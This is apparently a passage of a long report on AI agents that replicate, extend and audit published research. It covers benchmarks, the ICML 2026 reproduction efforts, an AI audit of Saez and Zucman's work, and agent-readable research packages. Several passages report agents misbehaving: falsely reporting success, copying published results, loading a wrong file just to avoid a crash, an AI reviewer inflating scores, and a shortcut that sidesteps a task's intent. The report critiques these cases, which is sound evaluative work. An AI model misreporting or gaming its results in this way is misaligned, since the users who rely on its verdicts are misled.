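The agent has to search for data, but it doesn't use what it finds. For the later stages, Nguyen and colleagues supplied the human replicators' data, so that a bad search wouldn't affect those stages. In the main test they also supplied the replicators' code, which the agent translated into Python where necessary. They scored the search only for the 19 studies whose new data are online.

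| Model | Facts about the study | Found at least one data source (of 19) | Found every source (of 19) | Plan | Running the analysis | Interpretation | Correct verdicts (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 12 | 3 | 79% | 95% | 91% | 30 |
| o3 | 61% | 11 | 3 | 84% | 95% | 95% | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 11 | 2 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 11 | 3 | 69% | 69% | 87% | 19 |

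GPT-5-mini did no better than an agent that always answered "held up", which would have got 20 verdicts right. GPT-5 scored 77%, but with only 39 claims, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, has accepted ReplicatorBench, according to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), but the Princeton team has paused adding new models.

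The search scores are rough. Graders compared each agent's links with those the human replicators had used, so an agent that found a different but suitable dataset got no credit. But a link to the US Census Bureau's main data site could count as finding one particular table there. Only about one in 14 of GPT-5's links was right, so a user would have had to sort through many unsuitable sources.

GPT-4o graded planning, running and interpretation, and the percentages depend on that choice of grader. When GPT-5 graded instead, o3's interpretation score fell from 95% to 72% and GPT-4o's fell from 82% to 53%. The verdicts are more reliable evidence because the graders compared them directly with the human replicators' conclusions.

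GPT-4o's runs produced 193 error messages, 124 of them from loading or reading data. GPT-5's produced 38 and o3's 35. Nguyen and colleagues counted these with a script that searched the logs for crashes, so the totals leave out errors that didn't cause a crash. A separate comparison suggests that such errors mattered. Making o3 translate the replicators' code into Python, instead of running it in the original language, raised its score for running the analysis from 69% to 95%. But its F1 score for verdicts rose only from 56 to 62, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to mistakes in translation.

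### One claim from data to verdict

One of the logs that Nguyen and colleagues print seems to concern a claim in McLaren's *The Cultural Divide in Europe* (2012), since the variables match. Using four rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2009, McLaren argued that people who worry about the effects of immigration on their country trust its political institutions less.

To test this on new data, an agent first has to choose a dataset. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes one option in SCORE as repeating the analysis on a "found" dataset, such as later years or a different country. Later rounds of the European Social Survey would be the obvious choice because they repeat the trust questions. The World Values Survey covers more of the world, but it measures confidence in parliament on a four-point scale, while the European survey measures trust on a scale from 0 to 10. An agent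 using it would have to decide whether the two questions capture the same attitude.

Even identically worded questions may measure different things in two surveys. McLaren notes that people who say they distrust parliament may be judging the political system or only the politicians in power. If a new government had taken office between the surveys, the answers could shift for reasons unrelated to immigration. McLaren guarded against this by also looking at trust in politicians and the legal system. An agent that tested only trust in parliament would miss this check.

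Comparing countries also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers wherever they live. Regression code would return a coefficient even if this assumption failed. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites earlier research in which the World Values Survey's value scales failed this condition outside advanced post-industrial democracies, while a values questionnaire in the European Social Survey did better.

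The agent also has to get the direction of each scale right. The name of a trust variable in the replicators' script suggests that they had reversed it, so that higher numbers mean more distrust. FORRT's *The Cultural Divide in Europe*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful human replications of McLaren's study. One found a coefficient of 0.183 with a standard error of 0.009. An agent that didn't reverse the trust scale would get −0.183, which is just as statistically significant, and would conclude that the claim had failed.

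The log shows that the agent made a simpler mistake. The replicators' script loads "data_clean_5pct.rds", but the agent left that step out of its Python version, and the program crashed. To fix the crash, the agent loaded "data_clean.rds", a different file in the same folder. The program then ran to the end, and the agent reached the wrong conclusion about the claim. If "data_clean.rds" had not existed, the program would have crashed again, and the agent might have found the right file.

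Matching a study's measures is difficult even with the original data. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and social policy. Both agents matched the published numbers when they had the original code. With only a description of the methods, they matched at most about 1% exactly, though Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%.

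Much of the difference came from how the authors had prepared the survey answers. The 1996 and 2006 rounds coded education differently, and the article doesn't explain how the authors sorted the codes into three levels. The 1996 income question used 999,996 to mark people who gave no answer. An agent that read this as an income would count those people among the richest in the survey. Different defensible choices in preparing the data changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people for each outcome.

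### When a variable stops measuring the same thing

Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, describe in detail how an agent extended a study to new data. In 2020, Hall and three colleagues published a study of universal vote-by-mail, in which a county sends every voter a ballot. The study covered elections in California, Utah and Washington up to 2018, and found that turnout rose slightly but neither party gained. Hall told the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science* that he gave Claude the paper and its replication files to plan the work. Claude Code then reproduced the main results exactly and extended the study to 2024 in under an hour. Straus independently collected the new data by hand and checked the analysis.

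The original study counted a California county as having universal vote-by-mail once it adopted the Voter's Choice Act, as five counties had by 2018. In 2020, California guaranteed every voter a mail ballot because of COVID, and it later made this permanent. Claude Code still used adoption of the Act as the criterion, so it coded 28 of the state's 58 counties as not having universal vote-by-mail in 2024, although they all had it.

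| Analysis, allowing for each county's own trend | Effect on Democratic vote share (points) | Effect on turnout (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, to 2018 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Claude Code, to 2024 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Straus, to 2024, same definition as Claude Code | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Straus, to 2024, all of California counted from 2020 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

On the same data, changing the definition more than doubled the estimated effect on the Democratic share. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so none of these estimates is precise. The effect is small under either definition.

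The bigger problem is that the method compares counties that have adopted universal vote-by-mail with counties that haven't, and after 2020 every county in the three states had adopted it, so the new elections provide little information about the effect. An agent that understood the method's assumptions would have told Hall this. Straus and Hall don't list the problem among Claude Code's errors in their summary, though Straus explains it in the audit. They do note that Claude Code redefined turnout using only votes for president, which left out some elections.

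A paper agent could make the same mistake. Its tool would take a column of zeros and ones marking which counties had universal vote-by-mail, and either definition would produce a valid column. The original analysis also measured the share of Californians who voted by mail. If that share had jumped in 2020 in the counties without the Act, the agent would have had reason to question its definition.

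### Whether agents check assumptions

When asked, agents can find analysis choices that might change a study's conclusions. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. A second system then listed the choices behind each finding, proposed defensible alternatives and reran the analysis. It flagged choices that might change the conclusion in 9.5% of the fully reproduced findings and passed them to experts.

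*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied a similar approach to 324 finance papers. On average, 68% of the alternative analyses found an effect in the published direction, but only 25% supported the published claim when statistical significance was also required. An agent may not learn from a paper which choices to test. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) examined ten papers and found that the published text mostly didn't mention the choices most likely to overturn the conclusion.

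These systems mainly vary the analysis of a study's own data, but a user with new data needs to know whether the method still applies. P-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *Fisher-R1* (2026), comes closer to addressing this by testing whether an agent picks a method that gives a valid p-value for a dataset. However, this test relies on a reference analysis for each question, which the user won't have.

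Having a person work with the agent doesn't guarantee that its choices get checked, either. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned preferences to AI agents working with expert analysts. The experts followed their agent's preference in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting. If an agent had proposed the Voter's Choice Act as the measure, most of the experts might have accepted it.

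### New data without an answer key

Rerunning a study is easier than testing it on new data, partly because the agent gets feedback. A missing package stops the program, and the user can compare the final number with the published one. On new data, a wrong file or an outdated definition may not stop the program, and an unexpected result could be correct.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports human attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, and only about half of the papers' findings held up. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that hides a real effect in 20% of its runs. If it reruns 100 studies that all reproduce, it will miss 20, and the user will know that each miss needs investigating. If it tests 100 claims on new data and 50 of them are true, it will report 60 failures, including ten caused by its own mistakes, which the user can't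 easily identify.

Before giving a paper agent new data, a user should write down what each variable measured in the original study and what it measures in hers, including the wording, units, codes for missing answers and any change in the rules behind it. It is better to do this before seeing the agent's list, because the experts followed their agents so readily. She should also tell the agent that "these data can't answer the question" is an acceptable reply.

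## Auditing published papers in bulk: ICML 2026 and the Saez-Zucman dispute

If an agent loads the wrong file while testing one study, it misleads the person who asked for the test. When somebody runs agents over a whole conference, or over everything two economists have written, the public sees the same mistake reported as an error in the original work. Bulk audits of both kinds appeared in 2026.

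### Two checks of one conference

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. The challenge ran from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Participants picked a paper, had an agent test its claims one by one, and published a logbook of the experiments, simplifications and failures. An automated judge then marked each claim, for example as verified, falsified, inconclusive or tested only at toy scale.

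*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that the challenge's 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. It also found at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

The logbooks varied greatly in quality. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a paper on a method for running language models on very long texts by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 ten maths problems. The model got 30% right, which is no evidence for or against the paper because the test never used the paper's method. *Falsification logbook* reports that all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning are false, after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables. One claim was that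 performance falls by 45% between two levels of difficulty, and the tables give 35%. If the arithmetic is right, the number needs correcting, but performance still falls as the problems get harder.

The scoring rewarded participants for testing many claims quickly. According to a recount posted in reply to ProCreations, who came second, the winner had 363 logbooks, or about 19 a day. The winner's 1,770 verified claims, 160 falsified claims and 3 toy-scale tests add up to 3,863 points only if a falsified claim earned two points, the same as a verified one. Participants therefore had no reason to favour either verdict.

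To guard against bad verdicts, the organisers told the judge not to trust an agent's own assessment of its work, as Salunkhe and colleagues note. This was sensible given how often agents in RECLAIM falsely reported success. The organisers also rechecked every claimed falsification. Some turned out to be wrong, while authors confirmed others and began corrections. Plushcap's summary of Abid's post doesn't include how many held up after rechecking, so the 23% is not an estimate of how many papers contain a false claim.

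Even a very accurate judge could have produced that 23%. The logbooks contain 35,908 claims, or about 16 verdicts per paper. If every claim were true and each verdict had an independent 1.6% chance of being a false alarm, about 23% of papers (1 − 0.984¹⁶) would have at least one false alarm. Some of the falsifications were real, so false alarms probably occurred at a rate below 1.6% or were concentrated in fewer papers. But counting papers with at least one problem makes a small error rate per claim look large.

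The confirmed flaws include an incorrect theorem about robustness, a training formula that didn't match the paper's code, and test scores distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts the same length. Another claim failed only after many steps, and short experiments had missed the counterexample. An agent that shortened the experiment to save money would have marked that claim as verified.

In a separate check, SAI Labs, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for oral presentation. Its agents extracted each paper's claims, downloaded the code and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, 92 papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in 34 of these papers, and more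 than 80% of the claims in only eight.

*OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the same 34 and eight, but out of 105 papers on which SAI completed a reproduction. It defines the 34 as papers with more than 40% of claims reproduced. "More than two" is probably a loose version of that, since two out of five is 40%. The eight papers are 9% of 92 and 8% of 105, so the choice of total barely matters for them.

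机器之心 overstates what SAI found when it describes only these eight as up to standard. Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code, and the failures included missing files, broken dependencies and public models that had since gone offline, as well as results that didn't match. A claim can fail for any of these reasons and still be true. The agents' own mistakes also count against the papers, and in RECLAIM agents often failed even when the authors had released everything.

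The challenge's 51% and SAI's 8% or 9% measure different things. A paper needed one verified claim to count towards the 51%, while a paper in SAI's study needed more than 80%. The challenge's 266 fully reproduced papers are a closer comparison, and at 12% they aren't far from SAI's figure. SAI also covered every oral paper, while participants in the challenge chose their own and could avoid expensive ones. 机器之心 puts the median cost of a full reproduction at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. Hugging Face gave its first 750 participants $20 of computing credit each, so it is not surprising that many tests were too small to settle a claim.

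### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of an audit's flags can be wrong even if the auditing agent judges most claims correctly. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 claims, 50 of which are false. It catches 80% of the false claims (40) and wrongly flags 20% of the 950 true ones (190). Only 40 of its 230 flags (17%) are correct.

If a share π of claims is false, and the agent flags a share s of the false claims and a share f of the true ones, the proportion of flags that are correct is πs / (πs + (1 − π)f). When π is small, f matters far more than s, as five versions of the example show. The last two assume that every agent has the original 80% and 20% rates and makes mistakes independently of the others.

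| Procedure | False claims flagged (of 50) | True claims flagged (of 950) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| One agent that catches 96% of false claims | 48 | 190 | 20% |
| One agent that wrongly fails only 2% of true claims | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Two agents must both flag the claim | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| Either of two agents flags it, and a third agrees | 38 | 68 | 36% |

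GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports the 96% figure, which comes from a test of 15 language models on medical papers in which researchers had planted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for 607 human reviewers in a 2008 study. The reviewers had not been told to list every error and may have stopped at the first serious one. The 96% is a catch rate, the s in the formula, and a model that flagged every sentence would score 100%. To know how many of the model's flags to believe, a user would also need f, the rate at which it flags correct passages.

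If the two agents tend to make the same mistakes, the 46% in the table falls back towards 17%. Checking against an outside source is more useful than checking with a second agent. Qazinform reports that Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab, had an AI model whose boiling points repeatedly differed from those in a standard reference database. Pios assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the error was in the database.

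Some audits of economics papers have found problems in most of the papers they covered. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an agent on the published code and data of 4,452 articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes an audit by *The Economist* and Refine, a company that checks research, of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Several AI models found 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper. After a person reviewed the serious ones, one paper in ten had a grave error.

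### The audit of Saez and Zucman

On 28 October 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen publicised an audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of the richest Americans' income and wealth have been influential in arguments for taxing them more. In *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) credited the audit to an anonymous reader. Californians were due to vote six days later on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents with more than $1 billion. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) disclose in *California Billionaires* that Saez advised on the tax's design without pay.

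The audit's page, also called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, describes the method. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper independently. They recalculated the main numbers from the authors' files, went back to the original sources where they could, and checked whether cited works supported the claims. A third agent, the adjudicator, tried to refute each reported problem and discarded those it refuted. It also looked for problems that both auditors had missed, then graded the remaining problems as major, moderate or minor.

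The page lists 2,035 problems, including 147 graded serious enough to change a headline number. According to Pielke, who has studied hurricane damage since the 1990s, the audit divides the 147 into 53 major defects and 94 contested choices. It also concludes that no problem overturned any paper's core result. The main results generally kept their direction, but their size often changed.

One of the major problems is in a July 2026 working paper by Ben Tippet and Zucman on a minimum tax for British households worth more than £100 million. Each household would pay the difference between 2% of its wealth and the income tax it already pays. Tippet and Zucman assume this income tax equals 0.2% of wealth, but according to the audit, the study they cite assumes 1.2% for fortunes between £100 million and £1 billion.

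For a household with £500 million, the minimum is £10 million. If it already pays 0.2% of its wealth in tax (£1 million), it owes another £9 million, but if it already pays 1.2% (£6 million), it owes only £4 million more. Across all households, the audit's correction lowers estimated revenue by 23%, from £10.41 billion to £8.01 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026). The audit records no response from the authors to this calculation. Tippet and Zucman had labelled the paper a discussion document that had not yet been peer reviewed. Readers can check this finding by looking up one number in the cited study.

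Other findings are disagreements about method. In one paper, Saez and Zucman count all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. The auditors estimate that the tax rate of the top 1% has fallen by 13 points since 1950 under the first assumption and by 8 to 10 under the second. Economists have defended both approaches, and the auditors rate the choice as a moderate problem. They also could not rebuild the paper's numbers from the public data files, which they list as a separate moderate problem. The fault could be in the files or in the agents.

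Economists were arguing about such choices long before the audit. In a reply printed in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), David Splinter disputes how Saez, Zucman and Thomas Piketty treat income hidden from the tax authorities, and notes that he had answered similar points in 2019 and 2020. In the other direction, *Top Wealth in America* argues that a rival team underestimated billionaires' shareholdings by a factor of 2.1.

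### Do the errors all point one way?

The most damaging figure in the audit is that 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim (703 overstate and 19 understate, by the page's counts). This is the strongest point in favour of Cowen's call for a "radical revaluation" of the work and the policies based on it. Careless mistakes should fall on both sides about equally, so the imbalance suggests that something other than carelessness is involved.

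That something could be the audit's grading rule, under which the adjudicator graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. Fixing an error that makes inequality look lower would strengthen a paper's claim that inequality is high, so the adjudicator could grade that error as minor. The 97% leaves out minor problems and covers 722 of the 2,035.

The meaning of "overstate" also depends on the claim. The audit's main complaint about a paper on measuring inequality in real time is that the paper's pandemic figures showed pre-tax income inequality barely changing, when the top 1% had in fact gained a lot. The paper claims its method is accurate, so the problem counts as overstating that accuracy, even though the figures made inequality look smaller.

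Research in general may lean the same way, because journals and researchers both favour striking results. This audit has no comparison group of other economists, so it can't show how unusual 97% is. Its results also can't be fairly compared with those for the sample from *The Economist* and Refine, because the two audits used different tools and different definitions of a serious error. Saez and Zucman's papers have about 15 problems each, against 42 in that sample, but 69% of their papers have at least one problem rated serious, against 10% with a grave error in the sample.

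### What has been checked since

Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed to its timing. According to El Espectador's *Proposición 40*, he also replied that many of the "errors" are choices of method, and that other economists had discussed the papers and later research had improved on them. The audit's own figures partly support him, since 94 of its 147 serious problems are contested choices. But his reply doesn't refute the 53 defects, and the audit's timing doesn't affect whether a number is right.

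Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, used AI to examine the audit and found that it was itself biased, according to El Espectador. His finding is a useful warning, but it is also an AI assessment and needs the same scrutiny. EconoTimes reported on the audit the day after Cowen's post and cited no independent review of the complete findings. Voters rejected Proposition 40 with 53% against, which settles the tax for now but does not resolve the dispute over the research.

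Pielke takes neither side on the economics. He welcomes easier replication and thinks it will turn up both genuine errors and false claims of error, which researchers can tell apart only if the replications are themselves replicable. He objects that the auditors released neither code nor data. In his own replication of a 1999 paper on El Niño and hurricane damage, he lists his changes to the temperature record, the threshold for an El Niño year and the adjustment of damage figures, so readers who disagree can see which choice to dispute. He also reports that the update reduced the number of El Niño years from 22 to 20.

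### What an audit has to publish

To check each finding, an outsider needs the code, the input data and a record of the run that produced the audit's number. The British tax estimate, for example, depends on the rate households already pay, how many fall in each wealth band and how they respond to the tax. With the code, Tippet and Zucman could change only the 0.2% and see whether the revenue falls to £8.01 billion, instead of having to guess what else the auditors changed.

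An agent told to find errors may report too many, just as Claude Code reported far more support for a hypothesis when Alizadeh and colleagues asked it to look for support. The auditors should also publish the problems that the adjudicator discarded, with reasons. If it discarded half of what the first two agents reported, those agents were often wrong, and it probably missed some of their mistakes.

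Auditors can measure the false alarm rate by running the same procedure on papers that experts have checked line by line, some with planted errors and some without. Running it on similar papers by economists with other views would provide the missing comparison group. The open-source workflow of Schwartz and colleagues makes this possible because anyone can apply it to any economics article with published code and data, whoever wrote it.

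Auditors should send their findings to a paper's authors before making them public. Authors know why they made their choices and can often settle a factual point in minutes, as some in the ICML challenge did when they confirmed a flaw. Auditors should publish the authors' replies alongside the findings, including replies they reject.

An auditor's name matters less when every calculation is open, but readers still can't ask an anonymous auditor whether they audited ten economists and published only the worst result.

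Economists with no stake in the dispute could check the audit by drawing 30 of the 147 serious problems at random and working through them by hand. If 24 held up, the share of sound findings among all 147 would probably be between about 60% and 92%. That would distinguish a mostly correct audit from one like the first row of the table above, where five in six flags are wrong.

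## Agent-Native Research Artifacts: publishing in a form that agents can run

The audit of Saez and Zucman is hard to check because the auditors released neither code nor data. An agent reproducing an ordinary paper has a milder version of this problem, because it has to work out what the authors did from prose and whatever code they published. In April 2026, *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposed that researchers instead publish their work as an Agent-Native Research Artifact, a folder of linked files that an agent can search and run. Jiachen Liu, Jiaxin Pei and their colleagues want this folder to become the main record of a study, from which an agent could generate a readable paper, slides or an interactive demo.

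### What papers leave out

The team first complains that papers omit failed attempts, a problem it calls the "storytelling tax". Its blog post, also called *The Last Human-Written Paper*, gives the example of a project that tests whether a simpler function can replace a standard one in a language model. The researchers hit five dead ends, changed direction once and succeeded once, but their paper describes only the success.

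To estimate what such failures cost, the team analysed 24,008 agent runs on 228 tasks. Runs that fell short of the target score used 59% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) and 90% of the money. The analysis doesn't measure how much of that cost a record of earlier failures would prevent. At most seven of the tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended AI research problems, so most of the runs weren't research in the usual sense.

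The second complaint, the "engineering tax", is that authors write enough detail to convince a reviewer but not enough for an agent to run the experiment. The evidence comes from the 8,921 requirements for reproducing machine learning papers. The papers specified half of these only in part and left out another 4%. The most common gap was a missing hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. A language model made these judgments from the papers' text alone, so some of the missing settings may be in the authors' code.

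### Four layers and one claim

The package has four folders, which the team calls layers.

| Folder | What it holds |
|---|---|
| logic | Claims, definitions, plans for testing each claim, and practical tricks |
| src | Code, settings with the reasons for them, and software versions |
| trace | A branching record of questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction |
| evidence | Exact results and raw logs |

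Links connect the folders, so an agent can start from a claim and find the numbers behind it. He, Liu and Chen (2026), who work with the same lab, follow one such claim in *From Prose to Properties*. It comes from a paper on predicting how well image classifiers will do on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The claim is that LCA distance, a measure of how serious a classifier's mistakes are, predicts this better than ordinary accuracy does on four named image collections.

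The claim's entry in the logic folder gives its wording, scope and status, and the result that would disprove it. It also points to the experiment that tests the claim, which leads to a table of correlations in the evidence folder, rounded here to two decimals:

| Image collection | Correlation using accuracy | Correlation using LCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.14 | 0.88 |
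| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| ObjectNet | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-v2 (outside the claim) | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The claim holds for all four collections it names, and the table also shows where it does not hold. The team built this package from a finished paper, so the evidence goes back only to a published table and not to the individual scores behind the correlations. A package made during the research could link the claim to the output of each run.

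The experiment plans give the expected direction of a result, but the exact numbers are only in the evidence folder. If a tester gives an agent everything except that folder, the agent can't copy the published result as some agents did in RECLAIM.

### The recorder, the compiler and the reviewer

Filling in all these files by hand would be a lot of work, so the team wrote instructions that let a coding agent do it. The Live Research Manager runs at the end of each working session. It reads the researcher's conversation with the coding agent, along with the code changes and results, and picks out events such as decisions and dead ends. It labels each event as coming from the researcher or the AI, and an AI suggestion keeps that label until the researcher confirms it.

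The recorder keeps uncertain observations in a separate folder until the researcher seems to have settled them. One sign it uses is that she has changed topics and not returned within five turns. This is weak evidence, because people also drop a subject when they forget it or run out of time.

For older work, a compiler turns papers, code and any other records into the same format. A script then checks that the required files exist and the links work. None of the team's first 30 packages passed on the first attempt, but all passed within three rounds of fixes. The script also requires every package to contain at least one dead end in the research. Many papers don't report any, so the compiler has to find something in the text that it can describe as one. The team tells it not to invent results, but this rule encourages it to.

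The automated review has three levels. The first is the script, the second is an AI reviewer that reads the package and judges whether the evidence supports the claims, and the third is an agent that reruns the main experiments on a small scale. To test the second level, the team planted five errors in each of 23 packages, and the reviewer found 95 of the 115 errors (83%).

That rate is less informative than it looks, because three of the five kinds of error were broken links or missing fields, which the first-level script is supposed to catch. The other two kinds were claims broadened beyond their evidence and claims that recommended an approach listed as a dead end. Finding these took some reading, and the reviewer found all 46. But the team doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound packages, which matters as much here as in the audits of published papers. The reviewer's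 grades were also unreliable. It rounded the overall score up just enough to recommend acceptance for 17 of the 23 packages, although every package contained planted errors.

### Question answering and reproduction

In *Agent-Native Research Artifacts*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe tests in which the same agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked from either the package or the paper with the authors' code where it existed. Only this source material changed, while the task and the correct answers stayed the same.

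In the first test, the agents answered 450 questions about 23 machine learning papers and seven RE-Bench tasks. The package raised their score from 72.4% to 93.7%. The last column of this table, calculated from the published percentages, shows where the extra correct answers came from.

| Type of question | Questions | Package | Paper and code | Extra marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the published papers | 230 | 96.7% | 89.8% | 16 |
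| Facts about the RE-Bench tasks | 70 | 92.1% | 51.4% | 28 |
| Settings and other fine details | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% | 29 |
| Failed attempts | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% | 23 |

The two agents had different information. The compiler had also read the experts' lists of reproduction requirements and, for RE-Bench, the logs of earlier failed runs. The agent without the package had no source for most of the questions about failures. RE-Bench tasks have no published papers, so a language model wrote an account of the official solution for that agent to read, but it left out many details.

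The first row is the fairest comparison of the two formats, because the answers were in the papers. It shows a gain of about seven percentage points and accounts for only a sixth of the extra marks. The rest of the improvement shows mainly that agents answer better when they have more information. That supports publishing more, but authors could publish the same settings and failure logs in an ordinary supplement.

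In the second test, the agents tried to reproduce parts of 15 papers, with the expected numbers hidden. The reported success rate, weighted by task difficulty, rose from 57.4% to 64.4% with the package. On a reinforcement learning paper, the agent with the package rewrote the code in a different framework and trained 17 models, while the other agent struggled with the original software and completed three training attempts.

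The team's results are not entirely consistent. A plain average of the 15 scores in its detailed table gives 56.0% and 61.6%, a gain of 5.6 points instead of the reported 7.0. The text reports that the package lost on two papers, but in the table it is behind by five points or more on three. A more serious problem is that the compiler had read the same expert lists from which the graders took their criteria, so the agent with the package may have had hints about what the grader would look for. Rerunning the test with packages compiled from only the paper and its code would show how much the format itself contributes.

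### When a record of failures holds an agent back

The third test measured whether a record of failures helps an agent improve on earlier work. In five RE-Bench tasks, each agent started from the official solution and had eight hours and $50 to beat it. One agent had a package that included failed attempts from earlier runs, and the other had a paper-like description of the solution. The team removed any earlier attempt that had beaten the official score, so neither agent could copy a winning answer.

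The agent with the package made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks and finished with the better score on three. In one of the three, the agents had to build a system that used an old model, GPT-3.5, to write programs for 165 problems. The package contained a note that refining the model's instructions had not helped and that a library of hand-written solutions worked better. The agent with the package started on such a library after about ten minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours to reach the same idea. However, writing the answers by hand avoids the problem the task was meant to pose, so the package saved time partly by passing on a shortcut.

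On the other two tasks, the agent with the package took an early lead and then lost it. One task was to write a fast program for a kind of running total over 100 million numbers. The agent without the package noticed that the test numbers were small enough to compress, and compressing them made its program much faster. The agent with the package had the same idea seven minutes earlier but never tried it, and kept working on a design that its notes recommended.

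The second task was to train a small language model without several standard components. The agent with the package built one alternative design after another from its notes and scored 1.02, where lower is better. The other agent spent all eight hours on a single design and scored 0.69. When the team repeated both tasks with an older model, Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the package did better on both. On the language model task it scored 0.73, against 1.03 for the agent without the package.

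The team's explanation is that notes from earlier runs give a weaker model ideas it would not have found itself, but can distract a stronger one from better ideas of its own. The agents' logs fit this explanation, but each result comes from a single run, so some of the reversals could be due to chance. If the explanation is right, the notes will become less useful as models improve. The team suggests labelling each entry with the model that produced it, so that later agents can give old failures less weight.

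A recorded failure can also be wrong. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that an experiment may fail because of contamination or faulty equipment, and that someone could publish false failures to steer rivals away from a good idea. An agent that treats every recorded failure as final would make both problems worse.

### Costs, copying errors and flawed studies

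The recorder adds little work for a researcher who already does everything through a coding agent. Others have to fill in the files by hand or run the compiler on the finished paper, and the compiler can't recover anything the paper left out. Packages also need maintenance, because the software they depend on changes.

Publishing the record also exposes more of the researcher's work, and the team hasn't yet built a way to control who sees which parts. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind add that monitoring human scientists to collect such records would raise serious privacy problems. They also warn that experts may not be able to follow long agent logs, which would weaken human oversight. They therefore want packages to accompany readable papers, not replace them.

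The compiler can introduce errors. He and colleagues built a tool called ARATest that checks a claim against the table it cites, using fixed rules instead of a model's judgment. It could judge only 40 of 243 claims in 33 packages, and eight of those 40 contradicted their evidence. Four of the eight errors came from the original papers. One paper reported that its method trained a model 8.4 times as fast as a rival, but the times in its table give 8.7. The other four came from the packages. In a separate case, the compiler had swapped two column headings in a table, so an agent that followed the links correctly would have read the wrong numbers.

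Even a package without such errors can describe a flawed study. If Horvath had published one in 2013, his claim about cancer would have had working links to the code and its exact output, but the calibration function would still have been the wrong one. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) points out that a package can also include both an improvement and a later experiment in which the improvement disappeared, without stating how the two are related. The paper's language, Lara, lets authors declare that one result undermines another. A program then works out which claims still stand, but it can't check whether the measurements are accurate.

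In the package it published for its own paper, the team claims that records of failure are the most valuable part of the format. It cites the 35 questions about failed attempts and would count the claim as disproved if the package's advantage were below ten points. The advantage was 66 points, so the claim passes. But the other agent had no access to the failure logs, and almost any information given to only one agent would have passed the same test.

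The same package also shows how such a record can help a critic. An entry from March 2026, which an ordinary paper would probably have left out, describes a dead end. After the team added material to its packages, the score on questions about failures dropped to 57.5%, and trimming the code did not restore it. The final score was 81.4%, so the team was revising the packages while watching their results. If the final questions were the same ones, part of the gain may come from fitting the packages to the test.

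## Who checks the agents: an agent-run research community and proposed rules

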